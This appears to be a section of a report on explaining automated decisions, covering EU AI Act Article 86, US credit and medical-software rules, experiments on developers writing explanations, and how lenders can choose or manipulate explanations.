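The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

Unlike the GDPR right, the right in Article 86 does not depend on the decision being fully automated. A loan applicant could use it even if an officer had carefully considered the case. It also covers applicants, whereas Article 13 only requires providers to give information to deployers. But Article 86 applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the same right. An applicant refused by a fully automated system would therefore normally rely on the GDPR, and Article 86 matters most when a person and a system decide together.

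Patients may have no right to an explanation under Article 86. When a hospital uses AI built into a medical device, the article covers the resulting decision only if the system also has a use listed in Annex III, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency.

The wording leaves open how much the deployer has to explain. "Main elements of the decision" could mean only the factors the bank considered, or also how the model combined them. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by a federation of consumer organisations, argues for a demanding reading. BEUC argues that the standard from the Dun & Bradstreet case should apply here too, because that judgment also concerned a right to explanation and "meaningful" information. BEUC also thinks the explanation should tell people enough to recognise a breach of the Act, such as a lack of human oversight,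 so that they can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85.

The argument from purpose is persuasive, since a right to complain is of little use to someone who cannot see what went wrong. The argument from wording is weaker, because the CJEU interpreted the phrase "the logic involved", whereas Article 86 uses "the role of the AI system". BEUC also wants deployers to explain decisions without being asked, but the article only gives people a right to obtain an explanation. It also sets no deadline, so BEUC asks for a short, defined period within which a deployer must justify any refusal to explain.

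### Has Article 86 started to apply?

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The amended Article 113, which sets the dates, postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, including Articles 13 and 14. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the amendment leaves on the general timetable. The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the privacy think tank FPF, confirms that the general date of 2 August 2026 did not change.

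In practice, an applicant may not be able to use it yet, for two reasons.

First, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, but the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in Article 6, one of the postponed provisions. A bank could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk under Annex III until December 2027. The applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to systems "listed in Annex III", and that the list is already public.

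The second reason is harder to answer. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before the new dates "only if, as from that date, those systems are subject to significant changes". Operators include deployers. The only exception is Article 5, which bans certain AI practices. Read literally, the provision exempts these operators from Article 86. If our bank has used its credit model since 2024, it would be exempt until the relevant date, 2 December 2027, and afterwards for as long as it made no significant change to the model's design. The same is true of every Annex III system in use today.

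This reading would leave Article 86 with almost nothing to apply to for its first 16 months, although the legislators chose not to postpone it. It also fits poorly with the preamble, which describes the exemption as a grace period for providers of high-risk systems and justifies it by the lack of standards and authorities. A bank does not need a technical standard to tell an applicant what role a model played in a refusal. Still, the words "this Regulation shall apply" are broad, and a court would need a strong reason to read an exception into them.

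In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), former AI Act negotiator Laura Caroli says that a hiring system marketed before December 2027 could stay outside the Act indefinitely unless someone substantially alters it. Critics in the article also warn that companies have an incentive to release risky systems before the deadline. The preamble widens this exemption by letting a provider keep selling units of the same design once one unit of that type and model is lawfully on the market. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if they were previously exempt.

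If Article 86 does bind deployers now, they would owe applicants explanations 16 months before Article 13 obliges providers to give deployers the information they need. A bank that buys its model from a supplier would have to obtain that information by contract.

Some official advice predates these changes. The Austrian Ministry of Social Affairs (2025) published a manual on how businesses should respond to Article 86 requests, and a companion manual for consumers gives 2 August 2026 as the start date. That date is still formally correct, but a consumer who relied on it could be surprised by the bank's answer. The GDPR right applies regardless, because the AI Act leaves data protection law in place.

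### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must generally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must either state the reasons or tell the applicant that they can request them. The duty applies whether a person, a formula or a machine-learning model made the decision, so an applicant's right to reasons does not depend on how much a human was involved, as it can in Europe.

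The lender must give specific reasons, including the principal ones. Under Regulation B, it is not enough to say that the applicant did not meet the lender's internal standards or that the applicant's credit score was too low. The official commentary adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. When a lender uses a scoring system, its reasons must relate to factors the system actually scored, and it may not leave out a principal reason because applicants would find it puzzling.

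According to the commentary, a lender also does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short. Our applicant's lender could therefore write "length of credit history" and "income" without mentioning that $70,000 or three years of history would have been enough. The European judgment requires an account of how the company used the person's data, while the US rule requires a short list of factors. More than one list can be correct, as the two baselines for this applicant showed.

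The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In Circular 2022-03, it said that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if this prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that a lender cannot use its failure to understand its own model as a defence. It added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to validate them. In Circular 2023-03, it warned lenders against picking the closest reason on the sample form when that is not the real reason. For example, if a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

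These circulars are guidance on how the bureau reads the law, and the bureau can withdraw them without changing the regulation. In May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice, so lenders should check that a circular is still in effect before relying on it. The requirement to give specific principal reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B, so it applies with or without the circulars.

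### Medical software that a clinician can check

US medical device law uses explanation differently. Since the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises clinicians has not counted as a medical device, which spares its developer from regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify, the software must meet four criteria:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as X-rays or heart traces.
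- It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decisions on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

The last criterion makes explanation a condition for avoiding regulation. A developer can instead keep its method opaque and have the product regulated as a device. Some products are regulated even if they explain their output. A system that reads X-rays, for example, fails the first criterion however good its heat maps are.

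In its revised January 2026 guidance on clinical decision support software, the FDA recommends that developers describe the intended use, the inputs, the underlying logic, the data behind the software and the validation results in language the clinician can understand. The software should also show relevant facts about the patient and point out missing information. The agency treats urgent uses differently because a clinician who has to act within minutes may not have time to review all this.

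Before the revision, the agency expected software in this category to offer a range of options. It now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

The criterion concerns only what the clinician is able to review. The experiments on advice-taking give reason to doubt that clinicians actually carry out the review.

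### Five purposes behind the duties

These duties differ because they serve different purposes. The case of our refused loan applicant shows what each purpose requires.

Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act and the fourth US criterion for medical software are meant to help professionals use a system well. A loan officer, for example, needs to know how accurate the model is, for which applicants it tends to fail, and what its output means. She needs this information before she opens an applicant's file, and much of it is the same for every applicant.

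Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require companies to tell people in advance that they make automated decisions, and roughly how. The lender could say that it scores applicants on income, credit use and credit history, but it cannot yet say what counted against any applicant.

To correct an error, the applicant needs to see the figures the lender used. If his history is three years long but the lender entered "one year", that entry is the most useful thing the lender can show him, and the model's weights add little. The US list of reasons can also help by showing him which entry to check.

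To contest the decision, the applicant needs to know how the lender got from his figures to the refusal. The CJEU based its standard on this purpose, and BEUC assigns the same purpose to Article 86. Correct data is not enough, because he may want to argue that one year of history should not count so heavily. The US duty also helps expose discrimination, because a lender that has to state its reasons cannot hide an unlawful one as easily.

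Providers must meet the AI Act's requirements before they can sell a high-risk system, and US developers can keep some clinical software out of device regulation by making it reviewable. Evidence that a system meets these conditions is mainly for regulators or assessors, who need to know how the system behaves across many cases.

One document is unlikely to serve all five. A technical file that satisfies an assessor would overwhelm the applicant, and the CJEU has ruled out a complex formula as an explanation for him. The assessor would learn almost nothing from a sentence about the applicant's credit history. But companies can produce these documents from the same analysis, if that analysis records how the model behaves in general and how it treated each person.

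The purposes also affect who has to cooperate. Under Article 86, the bank, as deployer, owes the applicant an explanation, but the provider decided years earlier what the system would record. If the provider built the system only for professional use, the bank may have accuracy figures for the whole model but no reliable explanation of why a particular applicant was refused.

### How policy documents define explanation

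In *Explainability in AI Policies*, Nannini, Balayn and Smith (2023) examined how well official documents dealt with such differences. They identified common themes in communications, reports, regulations and standards published since 2018 in the EU, the US and the UK. They then compared these with research on explanation algorithms, human-computer interaction and ethics to find gaps.

"Explainability in AI Policies" concludes that policies often rely on "coarse notions and requirements for explanations". It suggests this may be because policymakers treat explanations mainly as a tool for managing risk, and because there is no agreement on what makes an algorithmic explanation valid or how feasible it is to provide one to everyone in an organisation who needs it. Even the people who write AI standards had no shared definitions of "explainability" and "interpretability", and the terms left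 open what type of explanation someone should give, why, and to whom.

One of the more developed definitions of explainability comes from the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, written by an expert group for the European Commission in 2019. The guidelines apply the term "explicability" to a system's capabilities, purpose and decisions. They distinguish technical explainability, which concerns whether people can understand and trace a system's decisions, from a wider kind that includes the reasons for building the system as it is. They acknowledge that a layperson, a regulator and a researcher need different explanations, but as ethical guidelines they give none of them a legal right to an explanation.

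Nannini and colleagues warn that vague terms give explanation providers a lot of discretion. A company could then claim to follow the principle while doing little, which they call ethics-washing. They similarly criticise the GDPR for setting no baseline for what type of explanation is sufficient. Their recommendations cover the definition, feasibility and usability of explanations, and they want the law to hold explanation providers accountable.

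The review predates the final AI Act and the Dun & Bradstreet judgment. In 2023 the Act was still a draft, and its original version dealt with transparency mainly through Article 13, which serves the system's users. The final Act added Article 86, which gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment then supplied much of the baseline that the GDPR had lacked. It settled that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation, tied the content of that explanation to the person's ability to contest the decision, and let authorities and courts make the final ruling on trade secrets.

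There has been little progress on technical validity. No official text discussed here specifies how faithful a post-hoc explanation has to be, which baseline a feature attribution should use, or how long a counterfactual must remain valid. Günther and colleagues, who use a refused loan as their example of Article 86, show that the last omission matters because an applicant can follow a formally correct counterfactual and still be refused.

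The European Commission must issue guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 13 and 14, but the amended provision listing these requirements does not include Article 86. The Commission and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, are also preparing joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR interact. These could be final by the end of 2026, according to *A view from Brussels* (2026), a June report from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. BEUC wants guidelines specifically on Article 86 and fears that without them the right could become "a purely formal obligation".

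## What happens when developers are told to provide explanations?

Laws and company policies seldom specify what a good explanation looks like, so someone, often a developer, has to turn a phrase such as "clear and meaningful" into a screen or a letter. One research group, mostly from Carnegie Mellon and Yale, has studied this step in two projects. In the first, a small team tried to write a better rule. In the second, 194 graduate students had to produce explanations that followed a written rule.

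### Ten weeks of drafting and evading a rule

*Regulating Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (Nahar, Rowlett and colleagues, 2024) describes the first project. Two undergraduates led the work, one with a background in sociology and health policy and the other in computer science. Each had a doctoral student and a professor as advisers.

After a week of background reading, they repeated a cycle for seven weeks. The policy student drafted a rule on explaining AI systems. The computing student tried to comply with it, using models that predicted outcomes such as heart disease or loan defaults. She often also tried to evade it by designing an obviously bad model or explanation that still met the wording. The whole team then discussed the results, and the policy student wrote a new draft.

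For one evasive explanation, she trained a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on unbalanced data so that its predictions would be biased. She then said that sepsis is more common in older people, so the model gives age a lot of weight above 50 and little weight below that. The policy side suspected a problem, and their questions helped reveal the bias. The team found that both sides could recognise a bad explanation within the first week, well before they could agree on what a good one would contain.

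The early drafts were vague, but this only became obvious when someone tried to follow them. One required developers to indicate the "confidence" of each output, and the next required them to disclose their method of "confidence scoring". The engineers asked whether this meant the model's confidence in its prediction, a score from the explanation tool, or the model's accuracy. The policy student then tried referring to "industry best practices", but the field had not agreed on any, and he eventually dropped the requirement.

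Rules about form caused a different problem. One draft limited explanations to three lines of 12-point type to prevent long, off-putting texts. The engineers could not fit in what they thought a reader needed, and the limit ruled out most graphics. When the team removed the limit, the explanations became longer but easier to understand.

Some disagreements came from assumptions that neither side had stated. The engineers first explained a heart-disease prediction by citing the patient's age and sex. They later added a SHAP chart that also showed cholesterol, which the policy side preferred because patients might be able to change their cholesterol. The engineers had also assumed that their readers were regulators and direct users, such as loan officers. The policy side made them consider the bank's customers, who would want to know why they had been refused loans.

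### Why the team wanted evidence from users

At first, the team accepted evidence that was easy to document, such as the data's source, the model's accuracy and SHAP charts. In the sixth week, an adviser suggested asking developers how they would ensure that users did not misunderstand the model's output. None of the existing evidence covered this. A rule can set a reading level, but a text at that level may still confuse people, so the team concluded that developers would often need to test explanations on human subjects.

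Not every later draft applied the lesson. The draft from week seven named its audiences, stated its purpose and required plain language at an eighth-grade reading level (about age 13 or 14). Nahar and colleagues point out in their own critique that it did not require any assurance that the explanations worked.

They were still optimistic. They had doubted that people from such different fields could agree on a rule, yet two undergraduates with expert guidance produced drafts that satisfied everyone involved. They recommend that policymakers work with engineers for weeks rather than hold short workshops, and suggest that agencies could recruit students, interns or freelancers for this work.

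This is good evidence that close collaboration improves a draft, but the people who judged the rule had also helped to write it. The computing student could also ask the policy student twice a week what he meant, while developers who have to follow a law or a company policy usually have only the text.

### Six versions of a policy

In the second project, Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2026) tested what developers do with the text. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* reports two experiments in a graduate course on software engineering and machine learning. Most participants in the first experiment had worked as software engineers or data scientists.

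Their task was to explain a hypothetical low-cost device that screens for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes. The device rates the disease from 0 (none) to 4 (severe) using an image of the eye and the patient's age and gender. Nurses or trained volunteers would use it at mobile clinics or in patients' homes. Participants received a working model and data. They had to write a general account of the system and explanations of individual results, and assess whether they had complied with their policy. The researchers designed the task to take about eight hours, after lectures, readings and a lab session on explanation methods.

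In the first experiment, 124 participants each received one of six policies at random. The short version was a single sentence from the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, calling for plain-language documentation and for explanations that are "clear, timely, and accessible". The long version added specific requirements, such as an eighth-grade reading level. Each version came in three forms. One gave the policy's purpose as effective collaboration between people and AI, one gave it as the dignity of individuals, and one gave no purpose. Participants had to discuss their compliance but lost no marks for failing to comply.

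The researchers then judged compliance themselves:

| Requirement | Policy that contained it | Solutions that complied | Did the long policy help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the system and the model's role | Both | 61% | Yes |
| Explain individual results, at least to an expert | Both | 68% | No |
| Make explanations clear and accessible to users | Both | 2% | No |
| Name the organisation responsible | Both | Almost none | No |
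| Give evidence of accuracy | Long only | 82% | No |
| Disclose personal data, limitations, mitigations and ways to report problems | Long only | Few | Yes |

Participants mostly provided what they already knew how to produce. They reported accuracy whether or not their policy required it. The long list made them more likely to cover topics such as the system's limitations, but many still left these out. It did not make their explanations clearer, even though it specified the reading level.

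The policy's stated purpose had almost no effect on participants' solutions. Those who read that the policy was meant to support collaboration were more likely to disclose limitations. Otherwise, the researchers could identify which purpose a participant had been given only when the solution contained the word "dignity".

### Claiming to comply

The participants' own assessments were much more favourable. They claimed that 31 solutions offered evidence of clear and accessible language, but the researchers agreed on only two. One participant called the language very plain because it explained what a confusion matrix is. Few patients would want this table, which compares a model's predictions with the correct answers. The researchers found no credible evidence, such as a readability score, that anyone had met the reading level, although free software can calculate a score in seconds.

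In *The Balancing Act of Policies in Developing Machine Learning Explanations*, a short paper on the same experiment, Tjaden (2025) reports that 58% of participants with the short policy claimed that their documentation served its purpose, compared with 28% of those with the long policy, even though only the long policy required evidence of this. Tjaden suggests that participants may have overlooked the purpose among the long policy's other requirements. It is also possible that the explicit request for evidence made them more cautious about claiming to have it.

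Some participants treated the policy as a list of items to include, without asking what a nurse or patient would do with them. A bank could take the same box-ticking approach. If a rule required our lender to disclose its model's limitations, the lender could add a paragraph on "reduced performance in sparse regions of the feature space" to every letter. The paragraph would be accurate and could satisfy an auditor, but a refused applicant would learn nothing from it.

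A few participants doubted that providing explanations was their job. One argued that complying fully takes time and causes stress, and that people don't typically expect perfect English from software experts.

### When compliance counted towards the grade

Participants in the first experiment may have had little reason to take the policy seriously. In the second, all 70 participants worked under the same policy, and the graders enforced it. The researchers also told them to write the general account as a handbook for nurses and volunteers, and the individual explanation as a handout for patients.

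Compliance rose, but most participants still failed to take the reader's point of view. Nahar and colleagues judged that nurses and patients would not have understood the participants' explanations.

Enforcement probably works best on requirements that a grader can check by looking for something on the page. A missing statement about personal data is easy to spot and add, but a participant who has written an incomprehensible handout has to notice the problem and know how to fix it.

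### Four ways of failing the reader

Nahar and colleagues sorted the faults in the explanations into four failure modes.

Some explanations were technically flawed or hard for anyone to interpret. One participant applied SHAP to an eye image, producing a value for every pixel, but printed only the top row's values as a list of numbers. Outright misunderstandings of the methods were uncommon, and more technical training could probably prevent them.

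The most common failure was writing for developers. In the first experiment, 79% of solutions reported Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, and 59% included a confusion matrix. Almost all (98%) highlighted parts of the eye image, often with no explanation of how to read the highlights. Yet 81% of participants had said they were writing for medical professionals and 48% for patients. Stronger enforcement did not reduce this problem, even though the policy required plain language.

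A third group of explanations depended on medical knowledge. Of the individual explanations meant for patients, 22% used terms such as "neovascularization" (the growth of new blood vessels) or "microaneurysms" (tiny bulges in vessel walls) without enough context for a patient to understand them. Replacing statistical jargon with these terms might help a doctor, but it does little for the patient.

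In the fourth failure mode, the explanation did not connect to the decisions people would make with the device. Some participants included a table showing that the model was less reliable for certain groups, but did not tell health workers to take extra care with patients from those groups. Most did not mention that a rating of 2 was the least likely to be correct. A nurse in a patient's home needs to know whether to refer the patient to a specialist, and would have had to work that out from the table.

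The researchers had expected good solutions to be short and to say in plain language what the rating means, that it could be wrong and how to decide what to do next. Participants usually provided far more, and over half aimed a single explanation at two or more audiences. One of the few accessible solutions compared the system to a helpful friend who sorts pictures.

Nahar and colleagues explain the pattern using research on how people learn to write. Inexperienced writers tend to write down their own thinking without revising it for a reader. The participants understood the model, so an explanation that matched their own understanding seemed clear to them. Still, almost all of them said they had found it difficult to write in plain language. One worried that simplifying would lose critical information, while technical terms would alienate non-specialists.

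### Would professionals do better?

The participants were early in their careers, had about a day for the task and could not talk to a nurse or patient. Working developers often know their product's field better and hear from its users, but they seem to struggle too. Mozilla Foundation's *AI Transparency in Practice*, a survey of people who build AI systems, found that they have difficulty giving different groups appropriate explanations, and that the information they provide differs noticeably from what they would recommend.

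Access to the people who will read an explanation may matter more than the developers' experience. In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) followed a Norwegian team for 18 months as it developed a system that predicts an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. The team included two researchers who specialised in explainable AI, but their explanation methods did not satisfy the hospital's clinicians. The team then tested prototypes with three clinicians, meeting them after each of nine infants had been screened and deciding what to build next. The explanation that worked was a simple graph of the predictions, which the clinicians could compare with their own assessments.

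This team also needed more than technical expertise, and made progress by watching the clinicians at work. However, the case concerns the clinicians' trust in the system and has no comparison group. It cannot show that the graph improved their decisions, especially since the team was allowed to reveal each prediction only after the clinicians had decided on treatment.

Another limitation of the eye-screening experiments is that the researchers judged the quality of the explanations themselves, without ratings from patients or nurses. They had interviewed patients, clinicians and regulators beforehand, but they acknowledge that their knowledge of the field may have made them harsher than ordinary readers would be. This matters less for some findings, such as how few solutions named the organisation responsible. Few patients would probably have understood Cohen's kappa, either.

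The comparison between the two experiments is weaker than the comparisons within the first, because different students took part in each and only the second group was told whom to write for. The rise in compliance might therefore be partly due to the clearer instructions as well as the grading. The clearer instructions also make the result on quality more striking, because participants who had been told who their readers were, and were being graded, still wrote mostly for experts.

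Some participants in the first experiment compared their policies with each other, which could have hidden an effect of the wording. Everyone in both experiments had a policy of some kind, so the results do not show how much worse the explanations would have been without one.

### The example of regulated industries

Critics could also reply that nobody expects a written rule to work alone. Makers of medical devices and aircraft software employ specialists and consultants rather than leaving compliance to a developer, and they check the work at several levels. On this view, the experiments found regulation ineffective because they left out the expertise and checks that make it work.

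Nahar and colleagues raise this objection themselves and accept much of it. They answer that such systems are slow and expensive, so they will be hard to extend to everyday AI products, many of which can still cause serious harm. Most projects have no access to anyone trained in designing explanations for users.

The objection is strongest for the product in the experiments, since a real eye-screening device would have to pass medical regulation. Even there, specialists do not guarantee a good explanation. The researchers reproduce what one commercial screening device offers its users, and they describe it as limited. The objection is weaker for a small company that sells software for sorting job applications, because the company may have no such specialists.

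Simpler forms of support might fill part of the gap. In *From Regulation to Requirements* (2026), 25 practitioners, most of them developers, rated their understanding of legal requirements at 3.29 on average before reading plain-language explanations and 4.17 afterwards. Such explanations would help with terms such as "proportionate", but the students already knew what "plain language" meant and still could not write it. *Writing Better Software Explanations* (Obaidi, Kremser and colleagues, 2026) tests a tool that addresses this problem more directly by checking a draft against a guideline and suggesting revisions. Six practitioners wrote explanations with and without the tool, and 17 surveyed users were more satisfied with those written with it. The explanations were about ordinary software problems rather than AI decisions, and the survey did not measure understanding.

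### Why the rule worked better for the people who wrote it

The two projects tested different things, so their conclusions about policy, the first optimistic and the second doubtful, don't necessarily conflict. The policy design project showed that a small team could agree on a reasonable rule and on explanations that satisfied it. The later experiments showed that developers who receive a similar rule in writing may do little with it.

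The computing student in the first project began with many of the same habits as the 194 participants in the experiments. Her side relied on technical evidence, struggled to judge what was too technical and overlooked the bank's customers. Each week, someone from another field told her what was missing, and she tried again. The participants' policy had some of the same requirements, including the reading level, but nobody outside their field read their drafts and sent them back for revision.

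This also helps to resolve a conflict over purpose. The first project concluded that a rule must state what the explanation is for and whom it should protect, but in the first experiment, stating a purpose changed almost nothing. The policy team discussed the purpose every week and used it to reject explanations that met the rule's wording but didn't serve its purpose, whereas in the experiment it was a line at the top of a page. A purpose may be useful mainly to people who evaluate explanations, which would make it worth stating even if developers ignore it.

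Feedback is only one possible reason for the difference. The computing student also had ten weeks, expert advisers and a project devoted to explanation, while the participants had about eight hours and were working for a grade. Neither project compared developers who had only the written rule with developers who also had regular criticism from readers, so the idea that such criticism helps is still a well-supported guess.

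## Who needs which explanation, and where do their interests conflict?

Developers benefit from readers' criticism only if they ask the right readers. In the van loan case, the people who built the model, the officer who uses it and the applicant it scored could all want different things from an explanation of the same refusal. A bank can settle some of these differences by writing more than one explanation, but others are conflicts of interest, where one party gains if another learns less.

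### What each party wants to find out

Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, sort the people with a stake in an AI system into five classes: developers, deployers, users, affected parties and regulators. Drawing on more than 100 publications, they list what these people want from explanations. The table below applies their classes to lending. It adds the provider, which sells the system, and a possible motive for each party to hide or distort the truth.

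| Party | What it wants to find out | Possible temptation |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Why the model makes mistakes and how to fix them | Awkward findings mean more work |
| Provider | Whether the system is good enough to sell | Competitors could copy an open model |
| Deployer, such as a bank | Whether the system is lawful and people will accept it | Refused applicants could complain or sue |
| Professional user, such as a loan officer | When to follow a recommendation | Managers could blame the officer for a bad loan |
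| Affected person | Whether the decision was fair and what to do next | A better-looking file could win a loan |
| Auditor or regulator | Whether the system is fair and lawful across many cases, and who is responsible | An auditor may depend on the provider for fees |

Langer and colleagues list 29 things that people want from explanations. They link 14 of these, including trust and usability, to users, but only four to affected people: fairness, informed consent, morality and security. Recourse and contestation are not on the list. The list reflects what researchers had chosen to write about, and when a publication did not specify who wanted something, Langer and colleagues mostly relied on common sense to decide. Most of the publications also claimed, without testing it, that explanations would meet these wishes.

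Deployers want people to accept the system, while affected people want it to be fair, and these aims can conflict. If a bank's model treats applicants unfairly, a soothing letter encourages them to accept the model and works against making it fair.

Langer and colleagues also propose a model of how explanations meet people's needs. A method produces information, the information helps a person understand the system, and this understanding affects whether the person gets what they wanted. The model can help locate where an explanation fails. For example, if a refused applicant fully understands the bank's letter but cannot act on it, a clearer letter will not help. However, a bank that only wants acceptance may be able to get it without improving anyone's understanding, since empty explanations sometimes raise trust as much as real ones.

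Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, interviewed 18 mid-career and senior professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems. Only about half said they always wanted explanations, or needed better ones than they already had. The interviews suggested that people need to know how a system fails and misleads as much as how it works, and need access to engineers and vendors they trust. Some also had to explain the system to someone else.

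All but two of the interviewees had worked in more than one role, and Hoffman and colleagues concluded that people in the same group can need different explanations. They mention an IBM demonstration with separate screens for a bank's customers, loan officers and data scientists. A loan officer who also trains new colleagues might need more than the loan officers' screen provides.

These results do not show that refused applicants can do without explanations. Hoffman and colleagues recruited people through professional contacts, and such people can often ask an engineer when something puzzles them, while a refused applicant has only the refusal letter.

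### When the explainer gains from acceptance

The party that explains a decision usually chooses the method, the baseline and the wording. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that the consequences of this depend on whether the explainer and the recipient want the same thing. The paper calls a context cooperative if they do, as when engineers debug their own model or a company works with doctors on software that detects skin cancer. A context is adversarial if their interests conflict, as when a bank refuses a loan and the applicant wants to contest the refusal as discriminatory. The bank then has no incentive to reveal anything the applicant could use against it.

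Laws call for explanations so that people can trust a decision, contest it or do better next time. Bordt and colleagues argue that only true explanations serve these purposes. But a complex model has no single true reason for a decision, so a bank can choose whichever defensible explanation suits it, and the applicant cannot prove it wrong.

Their experiments show how much choice a bank has:

- **The method.** Four attribution methods gave markedly different explanations of one model's prediction about one person.
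- **The counterfactual.** In a standard credit dataset with 20 inputs, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person.
- **The comparison group.** In a constructed example, comparing a person with their own group instead of the whole population shifted almost all the credit from one input to another. The earlier loan calculation had the same problem.
- **The model.** Two models that agreed on 94% of their predictions could have different SHAP explanations even for a person about whom they agreed. On the credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals for one model also worked for another.

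A regulator could remove some of this choice by prescribing a method and a baseline. The choice of model would be much harder to police, because a bank makes many small decisions when it trains one and can usually give a respectable reason for each.

The experiments show how much freedom banks have in choosing explanations, but not how often they use it to mislead. The division into two contexts is also rather stark. A bank wants reliable borrowers to come back, so it may share an applicant's interest in correcting an outdated address or paying down a credit card. Their interests conflict when an honest answer would help the applicant bring a claim, and a single letter may have to cover both matters.

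Bordt and colleagues expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate in this way, but they knew of no research that had tested such models in an adversarial setting.

### Explanations that look harmless

Dishonest providers can manipulate explanations as well as choose among honest ones. Bordt and colleagues cite research showing that someone who controls a model can make common explanation methods produce harmless-looking reasons without changing the model's decisions.

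*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that providers can choose among many possible explanations and still appear technically correct and compliant. In one of its examples, a bank uses alternative explanations to maintain an impression of fairness.

Readers are unlikely to notice that an explanation has been altered. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reports an experiment in which people made more unfair decisions with altered explanations than with the original ones. They rated the altered explanations about as transparent and useful as those from SHAP and LIME, and on most tasks they noticed nothing unusual. These participants were in the loan officer's position, so a human decision-maker may not protect the applicant if the provider also controls what the officer sees.

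Outsiders might do better by pooling evidence. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) considers a regulator or a group of users who collect many decisions and their explanations. A local explanation implies how the model treats similar people, so investigators can check it against the decisions those people received. For example, if a bank says that credit use hardly affected a refusal, but it approved several people who differed from the applicant only in their credit use, the explanation looks false.

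This check works only if investigators can find enough similar people. They might for a model with three inputs, but with hundreds of inputs, they would rarely find two applicants who were alike in every other respect.

### Letting the examiner ask the questions

Bordt and colleagues recommend that examiners ignore the explanations and test the decisions. An examiner who can submit cases to the bank's model could use her own dataset to compare approval rates for men and women. With access to the source code and training data, she could also check whether the bank had implemented its explanation method properly. She still could not say whether the bank had chosen the "correct" explanation, because no such explanation exists.

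In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) are more optimistic about explanations, provided that the regulator decides what the explanations must describe. In their economic model, a lender chooses a complex prediction model, and a regulator with different goals sees only a simple summary of it. The regulator can require a simple model, or allow a complex one and impose limits based on the summary. A general summary describes the model's average behaviour as well as possible, while a targeted one concentrates on the inputs most relevant to the conflict between lender and regulator, such as those that differ most between minority and other applicants.

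A test on credit records compared these options, using a lender's model trained on more than 500 inputs and over 200,000 borrowers. The unregulated lender was 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than minority applicants. A general summary reduced this gap to 0.9 points, and a targeted one reduced it almost to zero. Requiring a simple model reduced the gap by only 1.0 point and made the predictions considerably worse.

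Rudin's view that interpretable models can be just as accurate may still hold despite the last result, because the simple model here was a linear regression on a few variables and her argument covers a wider range of models. Blattner and colleagues also conclude that simple models can be the best choice when the two sides' goals are very different or when simplicity reduces accuracy only slightly.

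A targeted summary helps only a regulator who knows what to look for. A summary designed to reveal racial disparities could miss that a model underestimates risk in a recession, a problem Blattner and colleagues treated separately, with its own summary. An applicant who learned from such a summary that approval rates were equal would still not know why the bank refused him or whether it used the right address.

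### An account needs someone who can act on it

An explanation can reveal a problem without anyone having to fix it. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. If a data protection authority investigates a lender, the lender is the actor and the authority is the forum. The lender's explanation is only one part of this process, which might end with an order to change the model.

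Developers often use explanation methods to check their own systems. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, points out that the developer then produces the information, judges it and decides what to do about it, which creates a conflict of interest. No outsider can force a change, the public cannot see the process, and fewer kinds of expertise go into it.

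Companies that judge their own compliance can also come to define what compliance means. Metcalf and colleagues warn that an assessment may become a formality, recording that the company examined its system but not what it found. The students made a similar mistake on a small scale when they certified their own explanations as clear, although the researchers mostly disagreed.

Metcalf and colleagues describe an assessment of Facebook's effect on human rights in Myanmar, which the company commissioned from a consulting firm in 2018. Critics accused Facebook of playing a key role in a conflict that drove 650,000 Rohingya refugees into Bangladesh. The report covered effects on rights such as security and privacy but did not mention the refugee crisis. Facebook removed some pages and accounts linked to the military, partly because of public pressure. But no outside body had the power to demand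 more, and Metcalf and colleagues found that Facebook had faced no firm consequences.

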